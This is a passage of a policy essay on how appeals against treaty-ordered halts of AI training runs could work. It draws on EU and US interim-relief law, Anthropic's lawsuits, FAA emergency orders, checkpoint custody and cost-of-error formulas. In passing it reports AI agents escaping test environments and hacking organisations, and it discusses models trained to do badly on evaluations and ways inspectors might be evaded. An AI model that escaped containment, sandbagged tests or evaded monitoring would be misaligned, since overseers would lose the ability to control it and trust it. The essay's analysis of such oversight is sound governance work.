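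Measures under Article 93 are called requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The EU courts would therefore presumably treat a request as a decision that the provider could challenge. Under Article 278, the restriction would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

It is doubtful whether the Commission could use Article 93 to halt training. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still at that stage. But providers of the most capable models must assess risks that may arise from development, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. The Commission could argue that pausing a run would reduce a systemic risk. The provider would have a serious argument that the power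 does not extend that far, which should be enough for a prima facie case.

A developer barred from selling a model in the EU can still sell it elsewhere and train its successor. It can later estimate its lost European revenue from its sales in other countries. A developer halted on day 60 has no finished model to sell, and its loss depends on how good the model would have been. That should make it somewhat easier for the halted developer to show irreparable harm.

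Suspending a sales restriction is safer than suspending a training halt, because the Commission can enforce the restriction again after the final ruling, as long as the developer has not published the weights in the meantime.

A large provider would need more than evidence of lost sales to have a recall suspended. OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly claim that a year without European revenue would bankrupt it. It could argue that customers who rebuilt their products around a competitor's model would never return, but it would have to show why it could not win them back. That would be difficult if customers could easily switch between models.

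A provider might do better if the AI Office demanded its source code, since it could argue, like Amazon, that nobody can take back a disclosed secret. The provider would have to explain why the Office's duty of confidentiality did not protect the secret, or it would fail for the same reason as ByteDance. Even if the provider proved irreparable harm, the judge would have to weigh that harm against public safety, as in Pfizer's case.

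No provider has had to make these arguments yet. In October 2026 the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January and eventually fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

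The research exemption may decide whether these inquiries lead to any action, because the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the EU courts accepted that reading, the Commission would have stronger grounds to intervene before a model's release, and perhaps during training.

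### The American test

American courts call a suspension of this kind a stay. The leading case is Nken v. Holder (2009), in which a man from Cameroon wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an order of the federal appeals court in Washington, lists the four things that a court considers:

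- whether the applicant has made a "strong showing" that it is likely to win;
- whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
- whether a stay will injure the other side;
- whether the public interest supports a stay.

If the other side is the government, the court combines the last two questions.

The American test requires a stronger legal case than the EU test does. In the EU courts, it can be enough that an argument deserves a full hearing, but an American court asks whether the argument will probably succeed. A developer with a plausible but uncertain objection to a trigger finding could therefore fail the first step of the American test.

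Financial loss, however, counts for more in the United States. A company often cannot recover such losses from the federal government even if it wins, and the D.C. Circuit treats unrecoverable losses as irreparable. If an AI treaty promised developers compensation for a wrongful halt, their losses would be recoverable, and a court would have less reason to lift the halt during the appeal.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

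In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to designations under one of them, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in a federal district court in California.

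The California judge, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking the measures before her until the final ruling. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* explains that she thought the government had probably acted illegally, partly by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She counted the continuing violation of the company's constitutional rights and the damage to its reputation as irreparable harm. Deals worth over $180 million had also fallen through, and Anthropic's chief financial officer projected that the company could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

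Lin saw little harm to the government because her injunction did not require the department to keep using Claude. For the same reason, she asked Anthropic to post a bond of only $100.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay. Its three judges agreed that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they considered it mostly financial, a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed it against the burden on the military of continuing to deal with an unwanted supplier in the middle of a war. They did not assess whether Anthropic was likely to win, because they thought this comparison was enough to decide the request.

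The two decisions conflict only in part, because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a ban across the federal government and a threat to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. She could block both and still leave the department free to choose another supplier. A stay from the D.C. Circuit would have suspended the department's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain. The judges did disagree about the harm to Anthropic. Lin treated the threat to its constitutional rights as a serious injury in itself, while the D.C. Circuit saw the harm as largely financial.

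A court could make a similar distinction in a dispute over a training halt. If the issuing body stopped one suspect run and also banned the developer from all other training, a judge could suspend the wider ban but keep the suspect run stopped. If the order covered only the suspect run, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would favour the government even more than it did in Anthropic's case, assuming the government supported the halt and had credible evidence of danger.

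Both courts have since decided the main cases as they decided the interim requests. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a database of American lawsuits, records that Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions on the use of its product.

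The D.C. Circuit also held that the need for speed allowed the department to hear Anthropic after excluding it. According to Bot Mutiny, the department sent its supporting material on 19 March, 16 days after the designation. With the same delay, a developer with 40 days of training left would lose 40% of that time before seeing the evidence it had to answer.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was still pending in October, according to Clearinghouse.

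These courts moved quickly by the standards of civil litigation. Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and delayed its effect by another seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to block it. On that schedule, the developer in the invented run would restart on day 84 and finish on day 124. The D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse a stay and 200 days to decide the case, even though it had expedited the proceedings. If the developer had to wait that long for a final ruling, it would stay halted until day 260.

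A treaty could apply Lin's seven-day delay to any order that lifts a halt. Amazon's suspension lasted six months before a higher judge set it aside, and a developer wrongly granted a similar suspension could finish its model in only 40 days.

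## Separate rules for emergency and ordinary halts

A treaty could also make the default rule depend on urgency. An appeal would suspend an ordinary halt but not an emergency one, and the body that issued an emergency halt would have to justify the emergency to an independent reviewer within days. American aviation law and the law of the sea are closer precedents than the Chicago Convention, which also has two rules but divides them by subject rather than urgency.

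### Grounding pilots and airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate that a pilot, an airline or a repair station needs to operate. Under *49 USC 44709*, an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, suspends the order. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to challenge the declaration, and the NTSB has five days to rule. If the NTSB finds no emergency, it suspends the order. It must decide the appeal itself within 60 days.

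If the developer in the invented run had the same rights and filed both challenges on day 62, with 40 days of training left, it would have a ruling on the emergency by day 67. If it won that ruling, it could finish training on day 107, 15 days before the deadline for the final decision. If it lost, it might wait until day 122 for the final decision and, after winning the appeal, finish on day 162. The five-day ruling would therefore largely decide whether the halt prevented anything.

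Congress added the five-day review in April 2000, after the FAA had grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatics pilot, for medical reasons although several doctors had found him fit to fly. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, none of the 24 petitions in the first six months succeeded. The NTSB's judge had to accept the FAA's allegations as true and could overrule it only for abusing its discretion. When asked for the article what could justify suspending an emergency order, he said it would be "hard to think of any" circumstances.

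One of the 24 was Esser, a pilot who had allegedly flown 13 commercial flights in January 1999 after his medical certificate expired. The FAA waited about 17 months, then declared an emergency and revoked his licence. The judge upheld the declaration, reasoning that "emergency" can also describe a serious situation that is not pressing.

The NTSB corrected part of this in the Federal Register (2003), where it told its judges to decide for themselves whether immediate action was appropriate. It gave neither side a formal burden of proof, but expected the FAA to start explaining the urgency in its orders, since a judge might otherwise rule without knowing the FAA's reasons. The judges still had to assume the allegations were true, because the NTSB wanted to leave factual disputes to the 60-day appeal.

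Some pilots can win under this rule. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) describes a pilot the FAA accused of refusing a random drug test by leaving before it was finished. He had paid for another test at the same facility within about three hours and passed it, so the judge suspended the order. But the rule did not protect Air Trek, a small airline, from an emergency revocation that the NTSB later found unsupported.

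Having the reviewer assume the facts would be a worse mistake in a dispute over a training halt, because the developer would mostly want to argue that the evaluators' tests were unreliable. A reviewer who had to accept the test results could almost never find that there was no emergency.

### How often the emergency label holds

The best figures come from the GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors. The FAA used emergency orders in 3,742 of the cases it closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, or 18% of its actions against certificates. The share rose from 10% in 1990 to 26% in 1996. One reason is that the FAA began handling minor violations with warning letters, which left fewer cases, and more serious ones. In 1990 it also decided to generally revoke a certificate immediately if the holder had shown they were unqualified. Emergency revocations then rose from 184 in 1990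 to between 264 and 382 a year.

Most of the accusations held up. More than three-quarters of the emergency cases ended with a suspension or revocation, and the FAA dropped fewer than 5% because there was no violation or too little evidence. The GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) found a somewhat higher failure rate for cases against small airlines and air taxis, with five of 52 emergency revocations between January 1987 and May 1991 later overturned or reduced.

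These figures show that the FAA usually had a real violation to punish, but a real violation may not be urgent. In half of the cases, the FAA issued the order more than about four months after learning of the violation, and the holder could keep flying in the meantime. Its regional offices also differed in how often they used emergency orders, with the Southwest office using them in 38% of its certificate actions and the Southern office in 14%. The auditors attributed this difference partly to different enforcement practices.

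The complaints have continued. Hassing, in *Acting unethically?*, argues that the FAA declares emergencies to get around a rule against bringing allegations more than six months old. He is a lawyer for a pilots' association, so he is not a neutral observer. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) issued an emergency order against StarFlite Aviation, a Texas charter company, for allegedly falsifying pilots' training records. The most recent entries it alleged were false dated from November 2024, 15 months earlier. But unqualified pilots can remain dangerous however long an investigation takes, and a slow investigation alone does not prove that the FAA misused its power.

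### Seabed miners, factories and mines

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives mining companies more protection than American pilots have. Under Article 18 of Annex III, the International Seabed Authority may suspend or terminate a company's contract rights only if the company has committed serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or has ignored a final ruling against it. Even then, the Authority has to wait until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court.

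The exception is an emergency order under Article 162(2)(w), which can stop operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, so the Authority can't use it merely because a company has been uncooperative. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. A halt over a model's ability to help with biological weapons could count as an emergency, while a halt over a late report or a missed security audit would normally wait for the appeal. The distinction would be harder to apply if a developer had failed to report a run because it was hiding something dangerous.

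The 1982 text also made emergency orders hard to keep in force. The Authority's Council needed a three-fourths majority to issue one, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it without any formal objection. One member could therefore end an order that nearly all the others supported. A 1994 agreement rewrote the Council's voting rules and seems to have removed this limit.

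American law treats factories and mines differently, although both can endanger workers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer that contests a citation in good faith does not have to fix the hazard until the review commission issues a final order. If the danger is imminent, the government has to ask a federal court to stop the work. The court can issue an order without hearing the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days.

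Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine operator generally must fix a hazard by the inspector's deadline even while it contests the citation. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order miners out of the affected area, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The review commission can grant temporary relief from some other orders, but only if the relief would not endanger miners.

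Like an order to leave a mine, a training halt would need to come before the danger grew. But a mine inspector can measure the methane and compare it with a legal limit, and the operator can clear the gas and resume work, perhaps the same day. An AI evaluator has less reliable instruments, and a developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability from a model. A quick outside check is therefore more important for an AI evaluator's decision than for a mine inspector's.

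### Preventing every halt from becoming an emergency

The issuing body would probably call nearly every halt an emergency, just as it would order immediate enforcement under the German rule, because officials would take more blame for a disaster than for a delayed product. If "emergency" meant only "serious", as it did in Esser's case, the ordinary rule would hardly ever apply.

The treaty should therefore treat a halt as urgent only if the issuing body shows that continued training could plausibly produce the dangerous ability, or let someone use it, before the reviewer is due to rule. If a review took 20 days, a halt on day 5 of the invented run might not qualify. A halt on day 60 probably would, because half of the remaining training would happen during the review. If reviews were faster, fewer halts would need to be classed as urgent.

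An independent reviewer with access to the evidence should then check within about five days whether the emergency label is justified. Five days is too short to settle what a model can do, but long enough to check that the evaluators tested the right checkpoint and to rerun some of the disputed tests. One law firm suggested a compromise to the NTSB in which, if the FAA swore that it believed in good faith that there was an imminent threat, its facts would count as true unless the pilot rebutted them. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could at least try to rebut the case for a halt with its own test results.

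If the issuing body had known about the results for weeks, the reviewer should ask why it waited. But the delay shouldn't automatically cancel the halt, since that would expose the public to a dangerous model just because officials were slow.

An emergency halt could also expire automatically, as some changes in the Scher draft would after thirty days. An independent reviewer should decide whether to extend it, since a member of a political council might block the extension to let its own developer resume training. If the reviewer missed the deadline or had no judges, training could resume under supervision, so that a dangerous model would still be under some control.

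A treaty could raise the burden of proof as a halt went on. According to the NTSB, one critic of the FAA's procedure, a transport union, proposed that the FAA should show it was likely to win, while another, a law office, wanted "clear and convincing evidence" of danger. Under a treaty, credible evidence might be enough for the first five days. By day 30, the issuing body might have to show that it would probably win, and a longer halt might require clear and convincing evidence.

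A burden of proof that rose over time would give the issuing body a reason to keep testing while the run was stopped. But if the tests stayed inconclusive, the developer would eventually resume training because nobody could prove the danger. The developer could also withhold access until the burden became too high to meet, so any time it spent obstructing the evaluators should not count toward the increase.

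### Between a full stop and free continuation

A reviewer can set interim conditions that fall between leaving the whole halt in force and letting the developer train as it likes. Both sides mainly need the run to be recoverable if the developer wins and the model to be under control if the developer loses, and several conditions could help with this.

**A sealed checkpoint.** Inspectors could watch the developer save and encrypt the day-60 checkpoint, then record its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Without the training algorithm's settings and the run's place in the data, the developer might not be able to resume smoothly, so the copy would have to include both. This would preserve 6 million chip-days of work for the developer and give both sides the same model to test for the appeal. Anyone could later recompute the hash to check that this copy was unchanged,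 but that wouldn't reveal whether the developer had secretly trained another one.

During an appeal, the model's weights could be encrypted and held in joint custody. The developer, the issuing body and the reviewer would each hold part of the key, and any two parts would be enough to decrypt the weights. This would prevent the developer from using or releasing the model alone, and the issuing body from reading trade secrets alone. A developer that won its appeal could recover its weights with the reviewer's help, even if the issuing body refused to cooperate. Inspectors would have to supervise the encryption, search for unencrypted copies and log every use of the key. Custody would fail if they missed a copy or if two key holders colluded.

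**Powering down the chips under inspection** gives the public the strongest assurance that the run has stopped, and it leaves the developer's data centre intact. It is also comparatively simple to verify. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside data-centre staff. Inspectors could also watch the power meter, since 100,000 H100 chips can draw about 70 megawatts. But a few hundred chips left running in a building that size might escape notice, and they could be enough to fine-tune the checkpoint. The developer might also continue the run at a site the inspectors don't know about.

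Idle chips are expensive, so the reviewer could let them run older models for customers while the checkpoint stayed locked. Inspectors would then have to tell inference from training. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to make this distinction, but their coalition would still have to develop them. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it uses much of its computing to generate answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

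During the appeal, the developer could continue a monitored run up to a fixed amount of computing. Evaluators would test each new checkpoint and stop the run if a score crossed an agreed line. The developer would keep making progress, and the public would have some warning before the model became more dangerous. Inspectors could verify the amount of computing from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The model's abilities would be harder to verify, because they might jump between two tests and the developer could train the model to do badly on the tests. An accurate count of the computing would also miss better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same number of chips.

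### Interim conditions on the 100-day run

On day 60 the issuing body declares an emergency, and the developer switches off its chips. Inspectors spend the first two days sealing the checkpoint and dividing the key. The developer files its challenges on day 62, and the reviewer rules on the emergency on day 67.

If the reviewer upholds the emergency and every chip stays off until the final ruling on day 122, the developer loses 6.2 million chip-days, slightly more than it had used on the whole run before the halt. Letting the developer use the chips to serve customers from day 67 would save up to 5.5 million of them. Letting it continue the run on 10,000 chips would help much less, because the developer would complete only 550,000 chip-days of training by day 122 and, if it won, finish about five days sooner. For a dangerous model, letting the chips do other work is therefore a better concession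 than letting training continue slowly.

With a 30-day expiry, the emergency halt would end on day 90 unless the reviewer confirmed it. If a developer restarted training then, it would still have eight days left on day 122, so a final ruling against it could still stop the run.

If the reviewer rejects the emergency claim on day 67, the appeal suspends the halt and the developer can finish training on day 107. To keep the final ruling useful, the reviewer could let the developer train at full speed but only up to a total of 9 million chip-days. The developer would reach that limit on day 97, wait for the ruling on day 122 and, if it won, finish on day 132. That is 25 days later than without a limit, but 30 days earlier than if its chips had stayed off throughout the appeal. But a model that has completed 90% of its training might be almost as capable as the finished one, so the reviewer should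 base the limit on the test results and set it well below the point where evaluators expect the danger to begin.

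## Which mistake is harder to undo

A reviewer who sets the conditions for an appeal has to act before anyone knows whether the halt was justified. The reviewer could wrongly keep the halt in force or wrongly let training continue. American courts have a simple formula for choosing between two such mistakes, but the result depends heavily on the numbers used.

### A formula for two kinds of mistake

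In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that a judge who has to act before the trial should choose the course that risks the smaller irreparable loss of legal rights. The judge estimates what each side would lose from a mistake and multiplies each loss by the chance of that mistake.

*Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (Mullenix, 1987) retells the example of a poor man who claims an extra $20 a month in welfare, which is worth $32 a month to him because it would let him buy food in bulk. The case will take five months, so he stands to lose $160 and the welfare agency $100, and neither could recover the loss afterwards. The judge gives him a 40% chance of winning. Refusing him the money has an expected cost of 40% of $160, or $64, while paying him has an expected cost of 60% of $100, or $60. He should therefore get the money while the case is pending,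 even though he will probably lose.

Judge Richard Posner turned this reasoning into a formula in a dispute over surgical staplers. A small manufacturer, Hospital Products, had dropped its distributor, which still held at least $10 million of unsold stock. The manufacturer was insolvent and probably could not have paid damages after a trial, so the court upheld an order that made it honour the contract in the meantime. Posner (1986) wrote in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* that a judge in this position must "minimize the costs of being mistaken".

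For a developer that wants a halt suspended, the formula says to suspend it only if

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the halt is wrong, *W* is the irreparable harm from a wrongful halt, and *D* is the irreparable harm from wrongful continuation. Posner also counts harm to third parties. For a training halt, these third parties would include the people a biological weapon might kill and the patients waiting for a medicine the model might help discover. The developer's losses from a justified halt do not count, because the developer had no right to continue the run.

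Mullenix objects that judges have to invent the numbers. She describes a court that tried to apply the formula and found a "moderate amount" of irreparable harm on one side, roughly the same on the other, and a "rather low" chance that the plaintiff would win. It refused the injunction because of that low chance, so the formula had added little to the judge's rough sense of who was right. Posner conceded that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and offered the formula to show how they relate.

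The danger with a training halt is that one of the two harms may be so large that the reviewer's view of who is right hardly affects the result.

### The 100-day run in dollars

The inputs in this example are illustrative. If an advanced chip costs $2 to $3 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million to $7.2 million a day, or $432 million to $648 million over a 90-day halt. The developer would also lose sales because its model came out later, so this example uses a total cost of $2 billion for a wrongful halt, with no compensation for the developer.

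Wrongful continuation usually does no damage, but occasionally it might do an enormous amount. *D* is therefore the chance that finishing a rightly halted run leads to a catastrophe that keeping the halt in force would have prevented, multiplied by the cost of that catastrophe. We assume such a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's yearly economic output.

If the halt has a 30% chance of being wrong, the developer's side of the formula is 30% of $2 billion, or $600 million. The other side is 70% of $10 trillion, or $7 trillion, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe. The two sides are equal when that chance is about 0.009%, or one in 11,700. If the chance is higher, the reviewer should keep the halt in force.

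Even if the halt is 90% likely to be wrong, the figure rises only to 0.18%, or about one in 560. So a developer could have an excellent case and still have to wait.

This result depends mostly on the example's assumption of $10 trillion in damage. In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but a much smaller one than the example assumes.

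| Assumed cost of the catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe that justifies keeping the halt, if it is 30% likely to be wrong | The same, if it is 90% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 0.009% | 0.18% |
| $1 trillion | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| $300 billion | 0.3% | 6% |
| $10 billion | 9% | No chance is high enough |

Raising the chance of error from 30% to 90% makes the required chance of catastrophe 21 times as high. Reducing the cost of the catastrophe from $10 trillion to $10 billion makes it a thousand times as high. If the catastrophe is human extinction, any dollar figure is arbitrary and the required chance falls to almost zero.

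No test of an AI model can distinguish a 0.001% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance, so an issuing body could defend nearly any halt by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. The treaty should therefore require evidence of a particular dangerous ability, and a plausible account of how it would cause harm, before the reviewer does any arithmetic. It could also fix the assumed severity of each type of catastrophe in advance, so that the parties do not argue about it in every appeal.

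The formula also misleads if *p* is the chance that the developer will win the appeal. A reviewer might annul the halt on a dangerous model because the issuing body had withheld its test results, much as a court annulled Yassin Kadi's first asset freeze.

Suppose the developer is 90% likely to win on such a ground, but the model is 70% likely to be above the trigger level. Multiplying the harm of a catastrophe by 10%, the developer's chance of losing, would ignore most of the danger. If the reviewer multiplies it by 70% instead, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify keeping the halt falls from 0.18% to about 0.03%. The reviewer should therefore estimate separately whether the order was lawful and whether the model is dangerous.

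### The value of waiting for test results

A halt also gives evaluators time to learn more about the model before anyone finishes training it. Economists developed a way to value such time for decisions about wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land whose development would be irreversible and whose preservation has uncertain benefits. If people will later learn what the land is worth, preserving it now has extra value because they can still develop it then. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

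The same reasoning applies to the day-60 checkpoint. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the finished model would be harmless and worth $20 billion, and a 10% chance that it would be dangerous. A dangerous model would have a 1% chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, which is $100 billion of expected damage. Finishing the model immediately is then worth $8 billion on average, which is $18 billion of expected benefit minus $10 billion of expected damage. Someone who had to choose on day 60 between finishing the model and abandoning it forever would finish it.

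But the reviewer can also wait. If waiting 20 days costs $500 million and the tests then show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer can finish it if it is harmless and abandon it if it is not. Waiting is then worth $17.5 billion on average, more than twice as much as finishing the model immediately.

Much less accurate tests would still make the wait worth its cost. If they never flagged a harmless model, they would need to catch only a little more than one dangerous model in 20. If they led the reviewer to abandon one harmless model in ten, they would need to catch about a quarter of the dangerous ones. If they revealed nothing, the wait would waste $500 million.

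Amodei argues in his September essay that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers can learn so much from current models about what can go wrong. A halt of a few weeks gives evaluators far less time, but it gives them a specific model to examine.

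The developer can reasonably reply that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Some facts about an AI model, however, only emerge through more training. Tests on the day-60 checkpoint can show what the model can do then, but they may not show what it would learn in the next 40 days. If further training is the only way to find out, waiting loses much of its value, and the reviewer might learn more from a short, supervised continuation.

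This reply is weaker when the finding that triggered the halt concerns an ability the checkpoint already has. Evaluators can then test the disputed ability without the developer training the model further during the appeal.

The OECD also notes that money spent on a policy can be as irrecoverable as a damaged environment. Its example is investment in fishing fleets, because specialised boats are hard to use for anything else. Chips are more flexible, since a developer barred from training could use them to serve customers, but any time the chips sit idle cannot be recovered.

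### Losses that nobody can reverse

The developer can restart training from a sealed checkpoint, but its competitors will have kept working during the halt. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day halt could therefore erase an American developer's whole lead over its domestic rivals and a quarter to a half of its lead over China.

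A company that falls behind can catch up later, as AI companies have done repeatedly, but in the meantime it may lose customers and staff who do not come back.

A rival outside the treaty could build the same dangerous model. If it would probably do so a few months later, keeping the halt in force might prevent only a tenth of the expected damage. The chance of catastrophe needed to justify the halt would then be ten times as high, at 0.09% or 1.8% in the two main versions of the example.

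The halt might even increase the danger if the rival is less careful. In a reply to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong commenter imagines a company that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

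Such arguments count a possible catastrophe as a cost of stopping the run as well as a cost of continuing it. If a halt raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe elsewhere by 0.01 percentage points, it would add $1 billion to the expected cost of stopping. But most developers probably consider themselves more careful than their rivals, so the reviewer should ask for evidence about a specific rival. Bringing every government with a frontier developer into the treaty would remove much of the problem.

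Deaths from delayed medicine are also irreversible, and the people who die have no part in the appeal. Amodei mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If a model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, delaying the treatment by 90 days would mean about 2,500 more deaths. At an assumed $10 million a life, this would add $25 billion to the harm of a wrongful halt. The reviewer should then keep the halt only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 0.12%, or 2.4% if the halt was 90% likely to be wrong.

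Halting one developer for 90 days would seldom delay a treatment by 90 days. Medical researchers could use other companies' models, and clinical trials would still take years. Halting every frontier training run would be more likely to cause such a delay. So an order against one developer mostly harms that developer, while an order against all developers preserves their relative positions but may harm the public more.

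If training wrongly continues, thieves might copy the finished model, and a later order to delete it would not remove their copy. Theft is a realistic worry even at a leading company. Amodei says that Anthropic recently delayed a model partly because its security had not reached the standard it wanted for the next generation.

A model can also do lasting harm before its developer releases it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) observes that a model may already be helping to build its successor inside the company while the public knows only the previous generation. If on day 150 the reviewer ordered the day-100 model deleted, the developer would still have 50 days of research that the model had helped produce. The reviewer would therefore have to forbid internal use as well as release during the appeal, and internal use is harder to police.

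Both mistakes can cause permanent harm, but the harm from a wrongful halt mostly grows day by day, so a faster ruling reduces it. Stealing a finished model may take a few hours, and a ruling the following week can't undo the theft. For a dangerous model, this difference favours keeping the halt in force and deciding the appeal quickly.

### What a six-week delay cost and bought

Some recent evidence about the effects of delay comes from Anthropic, which put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. It may delay further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

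*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the race is so close.

The six-week postponement may have gained the public only a few days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress toward more capable AI goes on without the new training run.

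If the same ratio held, a 90-day halt would delay dangerous capabilities in general by only about four to six days. This weakens any claim that stopping one run gives the world much more time. The case for the halt therefore has to rest on what thieves, criminals or the developer might do with the particular model it stops.

The estimate also weakens the developer's complaint. If its researchers can keep working during a halt, the halt may delay the company's progress by much less time than it lasts. The company would still lose sales, and a rival could release a better model first. Amodei's concern about the race is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because a company can lose its commercial lead even if the industry reaches a dangerous capability at about the same time as it would have without the halt.

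An imposed halt would probably cost more than Anthropic's delay, since a company that delays voluntarily can choose a convenient time. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use its computing power for their later training stages anyway. A developer halted on day 60 could not have planned around the interruption.

Restricting what a developer does with a finished model might have a larger effect than postponing a training run. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland reports that following this rule throughout the coming acceleration would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. If the wait were the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation,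 the first delay would be about two months and the second three and a half to five months. These figures are highly uncertain medians, and the longer delays would require applying the wait to every small improvement in a model.

A reviewer who suspends a halt during an appeal should forbid the developer from using the resulting model for AI research until the final ruling. Otherwise, a wrongful suspension could let the developer finish this model and also use it to develop the next one faster.

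The effect of any delay depends on the pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

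If AI progress is twice as fast as before, a 90-day halt loses a developer as much progress as a 180-day halt used to, and 40 days of training that should have been halted could add as much capability as 80 days did. Faster progress therefore makes both mistakes more serious, and it makes a slow appeal worse whether or not the halt stays in force during it.

### Estimating the chance of error

The reviewer needs at least a rough value for *p* within days of the halt, when the developer still holds most of the evidence. METR's investigation shows how difficult that could be. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. If a review of the hypothetical run took as long, it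 would end on day 138, more than five weeks after the run would have finished without a halt.

Even after 11 weeks, the evidence did not show precisely how much progress had sped up. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analytic choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

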